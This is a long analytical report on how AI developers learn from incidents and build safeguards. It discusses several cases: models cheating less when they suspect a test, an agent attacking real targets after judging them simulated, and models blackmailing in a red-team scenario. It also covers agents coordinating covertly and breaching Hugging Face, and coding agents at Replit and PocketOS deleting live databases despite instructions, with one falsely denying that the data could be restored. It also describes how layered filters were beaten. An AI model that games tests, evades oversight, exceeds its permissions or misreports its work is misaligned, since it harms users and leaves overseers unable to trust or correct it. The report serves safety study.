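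Anthropic also has an investigator review each transcript with tools for reading the model's internal activity, and a judge model scores from 1 to 10 how much the model's beliefs about being tested shaped its behavior. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic says little about whether awareness of being tested made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

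*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gave models a task with a tempting way to cheat. Fable 5.2, the public version of Mythos 5.2, cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when told at the start of the prompt that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but if it holds up, tests make the newer model look more honest than it is.

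OpenAI researchers found the opposite bias in their own models when they compared how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in tests and in real use (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*). All six models did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose made a large one. GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded 92% of the time when told that the test was about respecting warnings, and 18% when told that the same test was about resisting prompt injection, according to SEIKOURI's *AI Safety Scores Measure the Exam, Not the Agent*.

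These findings may be compatible. In the added line, peralice mentioned that the benchmark measured behaviour, which hinted at the test's purpose as well as its existence. Either way, developers cannot correct their results by a fixed amount, because the direction of the error depends on the model and on what it infers about the test's purpose.

Models also make the reverse mistake of treating reality as a test. The agent in AISI's July test tried to get malicious code into a real software project. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then recreated the situation in simulations, which they describe in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise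 evaluators not to dismiss bad behaviour just because the model wrote that nothing was real.

Test awareness can greatly weaken the limit that the rule of three places on a failure rate. Suppose that a model suspects a test in 96% of 10,000 clean runs, and that its behaviour in those runs reveals nothing about real use. Only 400 informative runs remain, so the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.03% to 0.75%, or up to 75,000 failures a day at ten million daily uses. This calculation is pessimistic, since suspicion probably does not make a run worthless, but no developer has published the figures needed for a better one.

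### Replaying real conversations

One way to look for unforeseen failures is to test models on real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took de-identified ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a newer model write the next reply. They then used software to search the replies for known and new kinds of misbehaviour. The models showed signs of knowing they were being tested about as rarely as they did in real use.

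Williams and colleagues compared these results with what happened after release, using four releases and about 1.3 million conversations. Where the frequency of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted a rise or fall in 12 of 13 comparable cases. Predictions from a set of deliberately difficult prompts were correct in seven. But across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate than assuming no change.

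This approach can find failures nobody has listed, at least in principle. GPT-5.1 used its web browsing tool to do sums, apparently because training had rewarded use of the tool. OpenAI calls this new behaviour "calculator hacking", and Williams and colleagues showed that their search would have found it before release. But they ran that search in hindsight, which is easier than recognising something new. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2. Most of that error came from differences between the simulated and real software environments.

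Even a perfect simulation would miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues set out to detect new misbehaviour that occurred in at least 0.003% of cases. At ten million uses a day, that rate would mean 300 failures a day. Their sample also left out business customers, coding agents and conversations with attached files. People may also use a more capable model for things they never tried with the old one.

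### Searching without past data

Engineers in older industries try to identify failures before they occur. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which the US military adopted in the late 1940s, a team lists each part of a system, the ways it could fail and the consequences. The team usually scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiplies the scores to set priorities. A failure scored 9, 3 and 8 (216) takes priority over one scored 5, 5 and 5 (125).

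Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works best when accidents start with a broken part. In the Hugging Face breach, the service that OpenAI's agents first used as a message board was working as designed. A team listing the ways the service could fail might have written "unavailable" or "delivers the wrong package" and never considered that agents could leave each other notes in it.

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, starts from control instead. It builds on an accident model called STAMP, which Srivastava and Sah consider particularly relevant to AI agents because it attributes accidents to inadequate control structures and not to isolated broken parts. Analysts name the losses they want to prevent, draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, and ask how each control action could be unsafe. For the action "pause the tests"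 at OpenAI, the four standard questions might have produced these answers:

1. **What if nobody takes the action when it is needed?** Staff see an alert but decide that the tests can continue.
2. **What if someone takes it when it does harm?** A shutdown erases the records that investigators need.
3. **What if it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order?** Staff pause the tests after agents have already reached another company.
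4. **What if it ends too soon or lasts too long?** The tests restart before anyone understands what the agents were doing.

The analysts then work out how each could happen. For example, staff might misread an alert because they cannot see the agents' messages. The first and last of these answers describe what happened in June and July 2026. Such a list is easy to write afterwards, but an analyst working beforehand would have had hundreds of other control actions to consider.

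There is some evidence that STPA finds hazards other methods miss. Leveson recounts in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that an analysis of the US missile defence system found so many unexamined ways it could launch by accident that deployment was delayed for six months. In *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), Shalaleh Rismani and colleagues applied both FMEA and STPA to text-to-image systems. They found social and ethical hazards in how models, users and development teams interacted, which examining the model alone would not have revealed. However, no study seems to have listed the hazards found by either method and counted how many were absent from the AI incident catalogues.

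Scenario exercises are better suited to finding failures in an organisation's response. Participants act out an invented emergency while organisers feed them new events. From January to August 2019, US health officials ran one called Crimson Contagion, about a flu pandemic that began in China. It exposed confusion over which agency was in charge and a shortage of protective equipment. The government had not fixed these problems when Covid-19 arrived months later, and both recurred.

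Red-teaming, in which people or AI systems try to make a model misbehave, can also be open-ended. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic researchers gave models control of a fictional company's email and let them discover that an executive planned to replace them and was having an affair. Models from several developers often tried to blackmail him. The researchers knew of no such case in real use, so the experiment demonstrated a capability that incident records could not have revealed. It does not show how often models would attempt blackmail outside an artificial scenario. Jones and colleagues note that a deliberate search can find behaviour too rare to occur in practice, and can miss common behaviour by looking in the wrong place.

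All of these methods depend on who takes part. The AI Incident Database's *Representation and Imagination for Preventing AI Harms* distinguishes "failures of imagination" from failures of representation, such as a passport photo checker that wrongly reported that Asian people's eyes were closed. A team that included more of the people affected could have caught many failures of representation before any incident occurred. The database is meant only to keep real failures of imagination from happening again.

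### Are some accidents unforeseeable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that systems with two properties will have serious accidents however hard people try to prevent them. They are complex, so small failures can combine in ways no one anticipated, and they are tightly coupled, so one problem leads to the next before anyone can step in. Perrow's main case was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators misunderstood the situation and cut back the cooling water. Perrow thought that adding safety devices might not help, because each one makes the system more complex.

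Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, replied with examples of organisations that run such systems with very few accidents. On the US aircraft carriers they studied, even the most junior sailor on deck could halt flight operations, crews trained constantly, and decisions in an emergency passed to whoever knew most about the problem, whatever their rank. Such crews look for small signs of trouble and act on them before they understand the cause, without predicting every accident.

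Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a history of accidents and near misses involving US nuclear weapons, and mostly agreed with Perrow. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an air base in Duluth shot at an intruder climbing the fence, probably a bear, and raised the alarm. At another base, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, and pilots ran to aircraft armed with nuclear weapons, thinking that war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them. Analysts would probably not have listed that sequence of events beforehand, but someone was still able to interrupt it.

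Perrow's theory is hard to refute, because a long period without accidents does not show that none will happen. The Berkeley group chose to study organisations that had already succeeded. Leveson and colleagues have argued that some of these organisations avoid accidents by keeping their systems loosely coupled, for instance by leaving wide gaps between aircraft. If so, those organisations are not counterexamples to Perrow's theory. The two sides partly answer different questions, since showing that good organisation makes accidents rarer does not show that it can eliminate them.

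AI systems fall on both sides of this argument. Knight Capital's automated trading was tightly coupled, and the firm had 45 minutes to understand a fault it had never seen. OpenAI's tests were complex enough to surprise the people running them, but about two months passed between the first notes that agents left each other and the break-in at Hugging Face. In that time, staff could have stopped the tests, as a carrier crew might have done, without foreseeing how they would end. But carrier crews have practised the same operations for decades. AI developers replace their models every few months, so the warning signs staff learn from one model may not hold for the next.

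## How does an incident record become a safeguard, and does it prevent repeats?

Many AI incidents resemble earlier ones, so developers could prevent some of them by studying the record. That takes seven steps:

1. Someone records what happened.
2. An analyst works out the causes.
3. The analyst describes those causes generally enough to cover similar failures in other systems.
4. Engineers turn the description into a requirement.
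5. They write a test that shows whether a system meets it.
6. They deploy a measure that passes the test.
7. Someone checks whether the failure happens again.

Public databases mostly stop after the first step. McGregor introduced the AI Incident Database (AIID) in 2020 with the idea that its users would do the rest. For example, a product manager planning a video service for children would read that YouTube Kids had recommended disturbing videos, and add requirements to prevent this. An engineer working on self-driving cars would read about a camera system in China that publicly shamed a woman for jaywalking after detecting her picture on the side of a bus. The engineer would then include pictures of people in the car's safety tests.

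### What happened at Replit

Replit is a platform where people create software by describing what they want to an AI agent. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was using it to build an app. After nine days of work, the agent deleted the app's live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning nobody was to change the software. According to SaaStr, the agent had received eleven warnings in capital letters.

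The agent then told Lemkin that the data could not be restored. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered it anyway.

When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had panicked after its database queries came back empty. This is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model generates an explanation the same way it generates any other text, and the agent had just been wrong about the backup. The setup is better established. Replit used a single database for both the development and live versions, and the agent could write to it. SaaStr admits it had never considered this possibility.

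### Working out the causes

Outsiders seldom know exactly why an AI system failed. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) proposes a way to make informed guesses. Its Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) taxonomy has three linked lists, which cover what a system was for, how its developers built it, and which technical faults could explain the harm.

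In one example, a man wrote "good morning" in a Facebook post, Facebook's software translated it as "attack them", and police arrested him. The news reports make clear that the software's goal was translation. The annotator looks up earlier incidents with the same goal to see how such systems usually work, and uses technical knowledge to infer the likely method. The annotator then uses incidents that share both the goal and the method to identify likely faults. For each label, the annotator cites a passage in the reports, explains the choice of label, and marks the label "known" or "potential".

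In the first 41 incidents, annotators assigned an average of 3.8 technical causes per incident and marked just over half of all labels as only potential. In the Replit incident, an annotator could mark the agent's access to live data as known, but could mark the agent's misreading of the empty results only as potential. An engineer would be wise to start with the known cause.

The GMF taxonomy leaves out non-technical causes. One such cause in the Facebook case was that, reportedly, no Arabic-speaking officer had read the original post before the arrest. A rule requiring police to have a person check the translation would have addressed this. McGregor wrote in 2020 that no technology could rule out such a mistranslation, and suggested labelling the text clearly as a machine translation.

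### From causes to requirements

A useful description of the causes at Replit is that an agent doing routine work could take a destructive action, and the only safeguard was a written instruction not to. Engineers can check any product for that condition and address it with the same few measures. A narrower description, such as "Replit's agent must not delete SaaStr's database during a freeze", would help almost nobody else, and a broader one, such as "agents must not do damage", is impossible to test.

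| Level | What went wrong at Replit | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | The agent could change live data | The agent's credentials cannot change live data | Use those credentials to try to delete a live table |
| Environment separation | The development and live versions shared a database | Each version has its own | Delete everything in development, then check the live app |
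| Backup | A restore was possible, but the agent denied it | A person can restore the data without the agent, from a copy that the agent cannot delete | Hold a restore drill |
| Confirmation | The agent ran destructive commands without approval | Software blocks such commands until a person has seen what would be lost and agreed | Send a delete command and check that it waits |
| Model behaviour | The agent ignored the freeze and gave false information | The model stops when told to, and reports accurately | Recreate the situation many times in a practice system and count the failures |

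These safeguards are not equally strong. If the database refuses the agent's credentials, the agent can't get in with them, whatever the model tries to do. A test of model behaviour only estimates how often the model fails. After 300 runs without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%, by the rule of three. Confirmation depends on people reading what they approve, and they may stop reading if the software asks too often.

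Better model behaviour is still worth having, because a useful agent needs permission to change some things, and it could misuse that permission.

### What Replit changed

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable". In a statement quoted by the technology site The Stack, Masad wrote that staff had worked over the weekend to begin separating development and live databases automatically. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reports that this separation then became standard for new apps.

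According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the live database and can only read a copy of it. But if the agent deletes a table or column from the development database, publishing the app applies the same change to the live one. Replit flags changes that could remove data, lets the user try them on a copy, and waits for approval, so the safeguard here depends on the user being careful. For example, someone who renames a table but fails to confirm that it is a rename will lose the data in it.

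Replit needed to change less about its backups. Replit (2025) had released a "time travel" feature two months before the incident, as well as previews of an app's earlier versions. But the agent had no access to the documentation on restoring data, which SaaStr reports Replit has since provided. Replit also announced a planning mode, in which users can talk to the agent without letting it change anything. SaaStr welcomed this but doubted that it would enforce a real code freeze.

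In September 2025, Replit let users choose how independently its agent works, up to "completely autonomous planning" (Replit, 2025). Users who choose that setting depend more on safeguards outside the model.

Older apps took longer to fix. Under Replit's previous system, a copy of an app used the same database as the original, so someone experimenting with the copy could change the original's live data. Replit shut down these shared databases on 8 June 2026, almost 11 months after the deletion.

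The last step is checking for recurrence. Replit doesn't appear to have published how many live databases its agent damaged before and after the changes. It could also count how often the live database rejects a command from the agent, since each of those commands might have deleted or otherwise changed data under the old setup.

### Do test suites cover the failures on record?

*The Agent Incident Registry* is designed for people who write tests for agents. A search of 17 kinds of source found 602 candidates, and merging duplicates left 487 records of events disclosed from 2022 to 2026. The registry lists the Replit incident among the failures with no attacker.

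| How the event came to light | Records | With real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in actual use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Vulnerability disclosed by its finder | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |
| **Total** | **487** | **184** |

The registry's makers compared these records with InjecAgent, a widely used test suite for agents. InjecAgent combines 17 tools that a user might give an agent with 62 instructions from an attacker to make 1,054 cases. In every case, a tool returns text in which the attacker has hidden an instruction. An agent could pass all 1,054 and still delete a live database when no attacker is involved.

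InjecAgent also covers only three of the registry's 12 "surfaces", or kinds of system: coding agents, browser agents and workplace assistants. It leaves out multi-agent systems and agent memory stores, among others. This count depends on how the registry maps InjecAgent's tools to its own categories. InjecAgent is meant to test only hidden instructions, so the gap is a problem only if a developer treats a good score as proof of general safety.

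A tester could recreate the conditions of the Replit incident without any malicious text by giving an agent a practice project, credentials for a simulated live database and an instruction to change nothing, then making its queries return no results. The tester would then ask the agent whether the data could be restored. Varying the task, the permissions and the available backups would show whether the agent had learned to handle this kind of situation in general or only this one case.

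One well-documented record is enough to justify such a test. But the registry's 487 records can't be used to calculate how often agents fail, because the registry has no figures for how many agents were in use or how many tasks they completed. The share of records that involve real harm, 38%, mostly reflects who published what. If researchers disclosed another 200 vulnerabilities that nobody had exploited, that share would fall to 27% even though agents were no safer.

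The mix of sources also affects comparisons between agents. Among generative systems that took some action themselves, 54% of the records for fully autonomous agents involve real harm, compared with 8% for assistants. But the records for assistants are mostly vulnerability reports and demonstrations, in which harm is rare. When the registry's makers gave each group in the full catalogue the same mix of sources, the shares were 45% for fully autonomous agents and 42% for assistants. Some of the groups behind these adjusted figures are tiny, so the records don't show whether autonomy is dangerous.

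The registry is also a poor guide to which safeguards work. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources don't show how any safeguard performed, and successful safeguards are rarely in the news. The registry's creators work for a company that sells security products for agents, which they disclose as a conflict of interest.

### Would existing filters have caught known failures?

Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *RealHarm*, tested safeguards on real failures. They reviewed more than 700 incidents and found 68 harmful chatbot conversations for which enough of the text was public. They ran these through ten moderation systems, which are filters meant to flag harmful text. They also rewrote the chatbot's side of each conversation to make it harmless, so they could count false alarms. This table shows some of the results, along with those for two general-purpose models given the same task.

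| System | Harmful conversations flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 10% | 0% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 12% | 0% |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 49% | 3% |
| LLM Guard | 76% | 40% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 88% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 8% |

The filters missed many failures because the wording wasn't offensive. A polite answer about a refund policy that doesn't exist passes a filter that has no access to the real policy. Many filters also check one message at a time, so they miss problems that develop over a conversation.

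General-purpose models did much better, but they had an advantage. Le Jeune and colleagues studied the same set of incidents, wrote definitions of ten kinds of harm, and then gave the models those definitions. A stricter test would use incidents that happened after the definitions were written. The sample is also small, and the models are now old.

Even a low rate of false alarms can be a nuisance. If a company's chatbot has 10,000 conversations a day, ten of them harmful, the filter with GPT-4o's rates would catch nine of the ten and wrongly flag about 760 others. The real number of false alarms would probably be lower, because the harmless conversations in the study were all about subjects that had caused trouble before.

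A text filter would not have protected Lemkin's database. It might have flagged the agent's false statement about the backup, but only if it had access to Replit's documentation.

### What organisations do after an incident

*When AI Fails, What's Next?* is the largest study of what follows an AI incident. It covers 9,705 entries from three catalogues, with one news article for each. A language model extracted every action taken in response and sorted them into 32 types. These types add actions such as lawsuits, compensation and denial to an earlier list of recommended safeguards.

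The model found no response for 2,803 entries (29%), but this isn't a measure of how many organisations did nothing. The share was 5% in the AIID and 35% in the OECD's monitor, which suggests that it depends heavily on the choice of articles. The study used the first article linked to each entry, and a company may fix the problem weeks after that article appears. Some articles may not have described an AI incident.

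Where there was a response, it was most often an investigation, which appeared in 30–43% of entries, depending on the catalogue. Organisations restricted or withdrew a system, or limited its use, in 20–25%. Outright denial appeared in only 3–4%, though a company that stays silent is unlikely to be counted. The researchers did not check whether anyone carried out the announced measures or whether the measures worked.

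Le Jeune and colleagues looked more narrowly at whether the chatbot changed. The organisation made no operational change in 69% of the incidents they reviewed, patched the system in 19%, and shut it down in 12%. These figures also come from public reports, so they leave out repairs that were not publicly reported.

In some well-documented cases, an incident has become an engineering requirement. In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about six metres while trying to pull over. Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles so that they would stay still after such a collision. But Cruise had already stopped its driverless service, and its owner later abandoned robotaxis, so there was little chance to see whether the fix worked on the road.

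Meta shut down Facebook's face recognition eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement, and Snap added safeguards to its chatbot, My AI. *Whose Risks Count?* attributes both changes to pressure from regulators, courts or the press. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data after a breach exposed conversations and payment details. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country, fixed several of the violations and then restored the service.

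Companies might learn more from each other if they shared their incident records, but fear of lawsuits discourages them. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) writes that the shared collection of incident data planned in 2018 has not materialised as hoped. McGregor now advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements that do not add to the company's liability. This could get fixes made, but it would not help other companies. Engineers who do not know which incident led to a requirement may also remove it later because they cannot see its purpose.

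### Known failures that happened again

In April 2026, nine months after the Replit deletion, an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental businesses. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6 in the coding tool Cursor. According to *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026), it was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging (test) environment when it hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. Its instructions prohibited destructive commands unless someone explicitly asked for them.

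The volume contained the live database. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that one command to the cloud provider, Railway, deleted the data and the backups. The outage lasted 30 hours. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists significant data loss, but PC Gamer's *Here we go again* (2026) says the incident ended well because Railway helped.

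PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, blamed the surrounding systems more than the model, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. Railway asked for no confirmation, stored the backups on the same volume as the live data, and issued credentials that worked across environments.

Replit's best-known fix, using two databases, would not have prevented the PocketOS incident, because PocketOS already had a separate development environment and the agent had credentials that reached beyond it. Someone who had learned only that fix from the Replit case would have missed the danger, but asking which destructive actions the agent could take might have revealed it. The backups also made the PocketOS case worse, because the company needed its provider's help to restore its data, whereas Lemkin could restore his as soon as he ignored the agent's advice.

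Publicity has not stopped lawyers from citing invented cases. In 2023 a US court fined two lawyers and their firm in *Mata v. Avianca* for citing cases that ChatGPT had made up, and newspapers around the world covered it. By the end of 2025, the researcher Damien Charlotin had listed several hundred court decisions involving suspected AI inventions. Far more lawyers were using AI by then, so the risk per document may have fallen. Replit could change its platform for every customer at once, but no single organisation can make every lawyer check every citation.

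The AIID could in principle measure repeats by counting "variants" of earlier incidents, but its editors still match reports by hand. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) describes software that suggests likely matches. It would save time, but it matches reports of the same event, not new events with the same cause.

The best measurement of learning from a known AI failure comes from facial analysis. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published an audit of software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ that classifies a person's gender from a photograph. The software misclassified up to 35% of darker-skinned women. *Actionable Auditing* (2019), by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini, repeated the test on newer versions and found that error rates for these women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points at all three companies.

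Raji and Buolamwini also tested software from two companies that the first audit had left out. Amazon's software was wrong for 31% of darker-skinned women, and software from Kairos, a smaller company, was wrong for 23%. Because both companies could have read the first audit, being named seems to have mattered more than having the information. The companies in the first audit also knew which photographs the test used, so some of their improvement may have been specific to those photographs.

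### Aviation and mining

Aviation is the usual example in arguments for keeping incident records. McGregor cites an 81-fold fall in deaths per passenger mile since 1970 and attributes it partly to the industry's systematic study of its failures. Engines, navigation and weather forecasts also improved over that period, so nobody can credit the whole fall to the records.

Individual safeguards are easier to trace. After the crash of TWA Flight 514 in 1974, the US aviation regulator required large airliners to carry a device that warns the crew when the ground is too close. Such crashes became much rarer but did not stop. In 1995 an American Airlines jet with a working device hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, and 159 people died. The warning had sounded only about 12 seconds before impact, because the device measured the distance to the ground directly below and could not detect a mountain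 ahead. This recurrence showed that the first requirement was too narrow, and regulators later required a version that compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of the terrain.

A cleaner comparison comes from mining. Since 2010, US law has required mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission to include their safety records in their financial reports, although the mine safety regulator already published the same records online. *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (Christensen et al., 2017) compared these mines with mines whose owners did not have to file such reports. It found that the requirement reduced injuries by 13%, citations for safety violations by 11%, and productivity by about 1%.

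The information was already public, so the mines cannot have learned much new from it. Managers probably acted because investors would now see the record, which fits the audit of facial analysis. But the result may not carry over to AI companies' filings, because mines report injuries and violations in standard categories, while AI companies mostly give general warnings. *Whose Risks Count?* found that only 23 of 1,901 incidents (1%) led a company to revise its warning in a way that referred to the incident.

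McGregor also points out that airliners all do roughly the same job in similar conditions, so a lesson from one usually applies to the rest, whereas people use AI for almost anything. Air crash investigators can also examine the wreckage and the flight recorder, while most people who analyse AI incidents have only news reports.

### Does this only prepare for the last failure?

In December 2001 a man tried to blow up an airliner with explosives in his shoes. US airports later made most passengers take off their shoes, and did so until 2025. In 2006 British police broke up a plot to use liquid explosives, and in 2009 a bomber hid explosives in his underwear. Critics of learning from incidents worry about this pattern, in which each safeguard is designed to stop the last attack and the next attacker gets around it.

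The criticism is strongest for fraud and other deliberate harm, because attackers can learn about safeguards and change their methods. Accidents don't adapt in this way, so when engineers separate a shared database to prevent data loss, nothing is trying to get around the fix. AI agents are somewhere in between. OpenAI's agents, for example, replaced their message board soon after losing it.

Accidents can still recur in a different form. In 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke up after a seal in one of its booster rockets failed. Seals had been damaged on earlier flights, and managers had come to accept the damage. NASA redesigned the joint, and it never caused another accident. In 2003 Columbia broke up because a piece of foam had hit its wing during launch. Foam had also come off on earlier flights, and managers had come to accept that too. Investigators concluded that NASA had not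 fixed the organisational causes of the first disaster.

The usual reply to the critics is that general conditions recur even when the details differ, so safeguards should address those conditions. Both pairs of cases support this. The lesson that damage on earlier flights doesn't prove the damage is safe applies to foam as well as seals, and in both the Replit and PocketOS incidents an agent had more power than its task needed.

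The condition that the Replit and PocketOS incidents share is easy to find now that both have happened. Before the PocketOS deletion, a reader of the Replit case could have drawn a dozen general lessons, including some that would not have helped prevent the deletion. Researchers could test more fairly whether such lessons prevent repeats. One group would write requirements using only the incidents recorded before a certain date, and another would judge how many later incidents those requirements would have prevented. No one seems to have done this for AI incidents on any scale, although the catalogues now have enough dated records to try.

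## How can safeguards be built for failures that no record contains?

Engineers can protect AI systems by limiting what a failure can do, without having to predict how it will start. A household fuse similarly cuts the current when too much flows through a circuit, whether the cause is a faulty kettle or a nail through a cable.

Engineers can make a failure less likely to cause harm, or make the harm smaller, without knowing how likely the failure is. Srivastava and Sah prove that, under simplifying assumptions, the probability that a failure causes harm equals the probability that the system acts on its faulty output. This probability depends on things a company can measure beforehand, such as how quickly staff notice a problem and how long they take to stop the system.

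An automatic halt after five minutes would have cut Knight Capital's $440 million loss to about $50 million, whatever the fault was, if the money was lost at a steady rate. Srivastava and Sah estimate that better oversight would reduce the expected loss to $74 million, but they assumed the key probability. Their example doesn't support their suggestion that organisations spend too much on improving models and too little on oversight, because better testing reduces the expected loss further, to $45 million.

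This reasoning covers only harm that begins with a malfunction, so it does not apply to "nudify" apps and other products built to do harm.

### Limiting the damage

Eight common measures work without a prediction of the cause, but each has gaps.

| Measure | Unknown failures it would limit | Unknown failures it would not limit |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | Those that need access the system lacks | Misuse of access the task requires |
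| Isolation | Those that would spread to other systems | Those that use a connection nobody noticed |
| Reversible actions | Mistakes that someone finds in time to undo | Leaked secrets, injuries and deaths |
| Spending and rate limits | Fast, repeated or expensive mistakes | One cheap but disastrous action |
| Staged release | Those common enough to affect early users | Rare or slow ones |
| Anomaly detection | Those that look unusual | Those that look like normal work |
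| Ability to stop and restore | Those still under way when someone notices | Damage that is already permanent |
| Prepared response team | Those that need quick, coordinated decisions | Those that nobody reports to the team |

Permissions and isolation are valuable because they work even if nobody notices a failure. Spending limits also work automatically, but companies have to set them for all their agents combined. An agent that can refund at most $1,000 a day cannot lose more than that however badly it goes wrong, but 10,000 copies of it could lose $10 million a day.

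Stock exchanges show that such limits can work for causes their designers never considered. US exchanges introduced automatic trading halts after the crash of 1987, and now pause all trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 share index falls 7% in a day. The COVID-19 pandemic triggered four of these pauses in March 2020.

In a staged release, a developer gives a new version to a few users first. Among 10,000 early users, a failure that affects one person in 1,000 is almost certain to appear, while one that affects one in a million has about a 1% chance of appearing. The developer also has to recognise the failure. In April 2025 OpenAI tried an update to ChatGPT on a small group of users, who seemed to like it. After the full release, the updated chatbot turned out to flatter people excessively, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. The trial had missed the problem because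 people often enjoy flattery, but OpenAI could restore the old version, which limited the harm.

Anomaly detection compares a system's activity with its usual pattern. This is difficult with agents because they can do damage using their authorized access. *Agent Incident Response*, published by the cyber-risk software company Kovrr, points out that an agent may use valid credentials through permitted interfaces, so a search for signs of hacking finds nothing. There may also be no malicious software to remove. The response team instead has to correct the agent's permissions, instructions or model version, and then repair the data it changed.

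Stopping a system quickly requires someone with the authority to do it. *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) reports that in December 2026 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, urged organisations to tighten access controls and authorise containment in advance. Restarting a system should be harder than stopping it. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, advises customers to require approval from several people before restoring a quarantined agent, to set up a safe fallback for any work that depends on the agent, and to test the whole procedure every quarter.

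### When layers fail together

Every safeguard has gaps, so engineers combine several. If three safeguards each miss 10% of dangerous actions, and their misses are independent, one in 1,000 dangerous actions gets past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

Now suppose that 5% of dangerous actions defeat all three for the same reason, perhaps because every safeguard relies on a log that the agent can edit. Each safeguard still misses 10% overall, so its own test results look the same. Among the other 95% of actions, each misses about 5.3%, and the total that gets through is:

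0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.0501

That is about 5%, or fifty times as many as before.

| Safeguards | Dangerous actions that get through, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Three independent | 10 |
| Three with a shared weakness | 501 |
| Four with the same shared weakness | 500 |
| Three with a shared weakness, plus an unrelated one that misses half | 251 |

Adding a mediocre safeguard of a different kind halves the number of failures that get past every safeguard here, while adding a fourth of the same kind barely reduces it. The company can't learn this from each safeguard's separate score, because if three safeguards each miss 10% of cases, the share that gets past all three could be anything from zero to 10%. It has to run the same cases through every safeguard and count the ones they all miss. Even then, it will find only the shared weaknesses that its test cases trigger.

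Failures are rarely independent, even when people try to make them so. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which students at two universities separately wrote 27 programs to the same specification. Each program was very reliable across a million test cases, but the programs failed on the same cases far more often than they would have by chance, partly because some cases were hard for everyone.

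Different AI models also often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. In one dataset, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. This is a problem if one model monitors another. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports on testimony that METR's president, Chris Painter, gave to Congress in October 2026. Painter said that frontier developers rely almost entirely on AI to monitor and restrain the models they test, because there is too much data for people to read.

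Safeguards can fail together even if they don't share a model. Filters trained on the same past incidents may all miss the same new one, and several alarms may all go to one tired employee. A backup is little help if the agent's credentials let it delete the backup along with the original, as happened at PocketOS.

Attackers look for weaknesses that safeguards share. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) put one filter on a chatbot's inputs and another on its outputs. On a set of requests for help with catastrophic misuse, none of the standard attacks got through. An attack that worked out how to beat each layer in turn, then combined the methods, succeeded 71% of the time.

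Experts interviewed by Johnson's publication, CyberScoop, recommend combining human oversight, technical controls and AI monitors. These should share fewer weaknesses. A firewall, for example, does not interpret an agent's messages, so a persuasive message cannot mislead it, though the person who configures it can still make a mistake.

### The federal readiness practices

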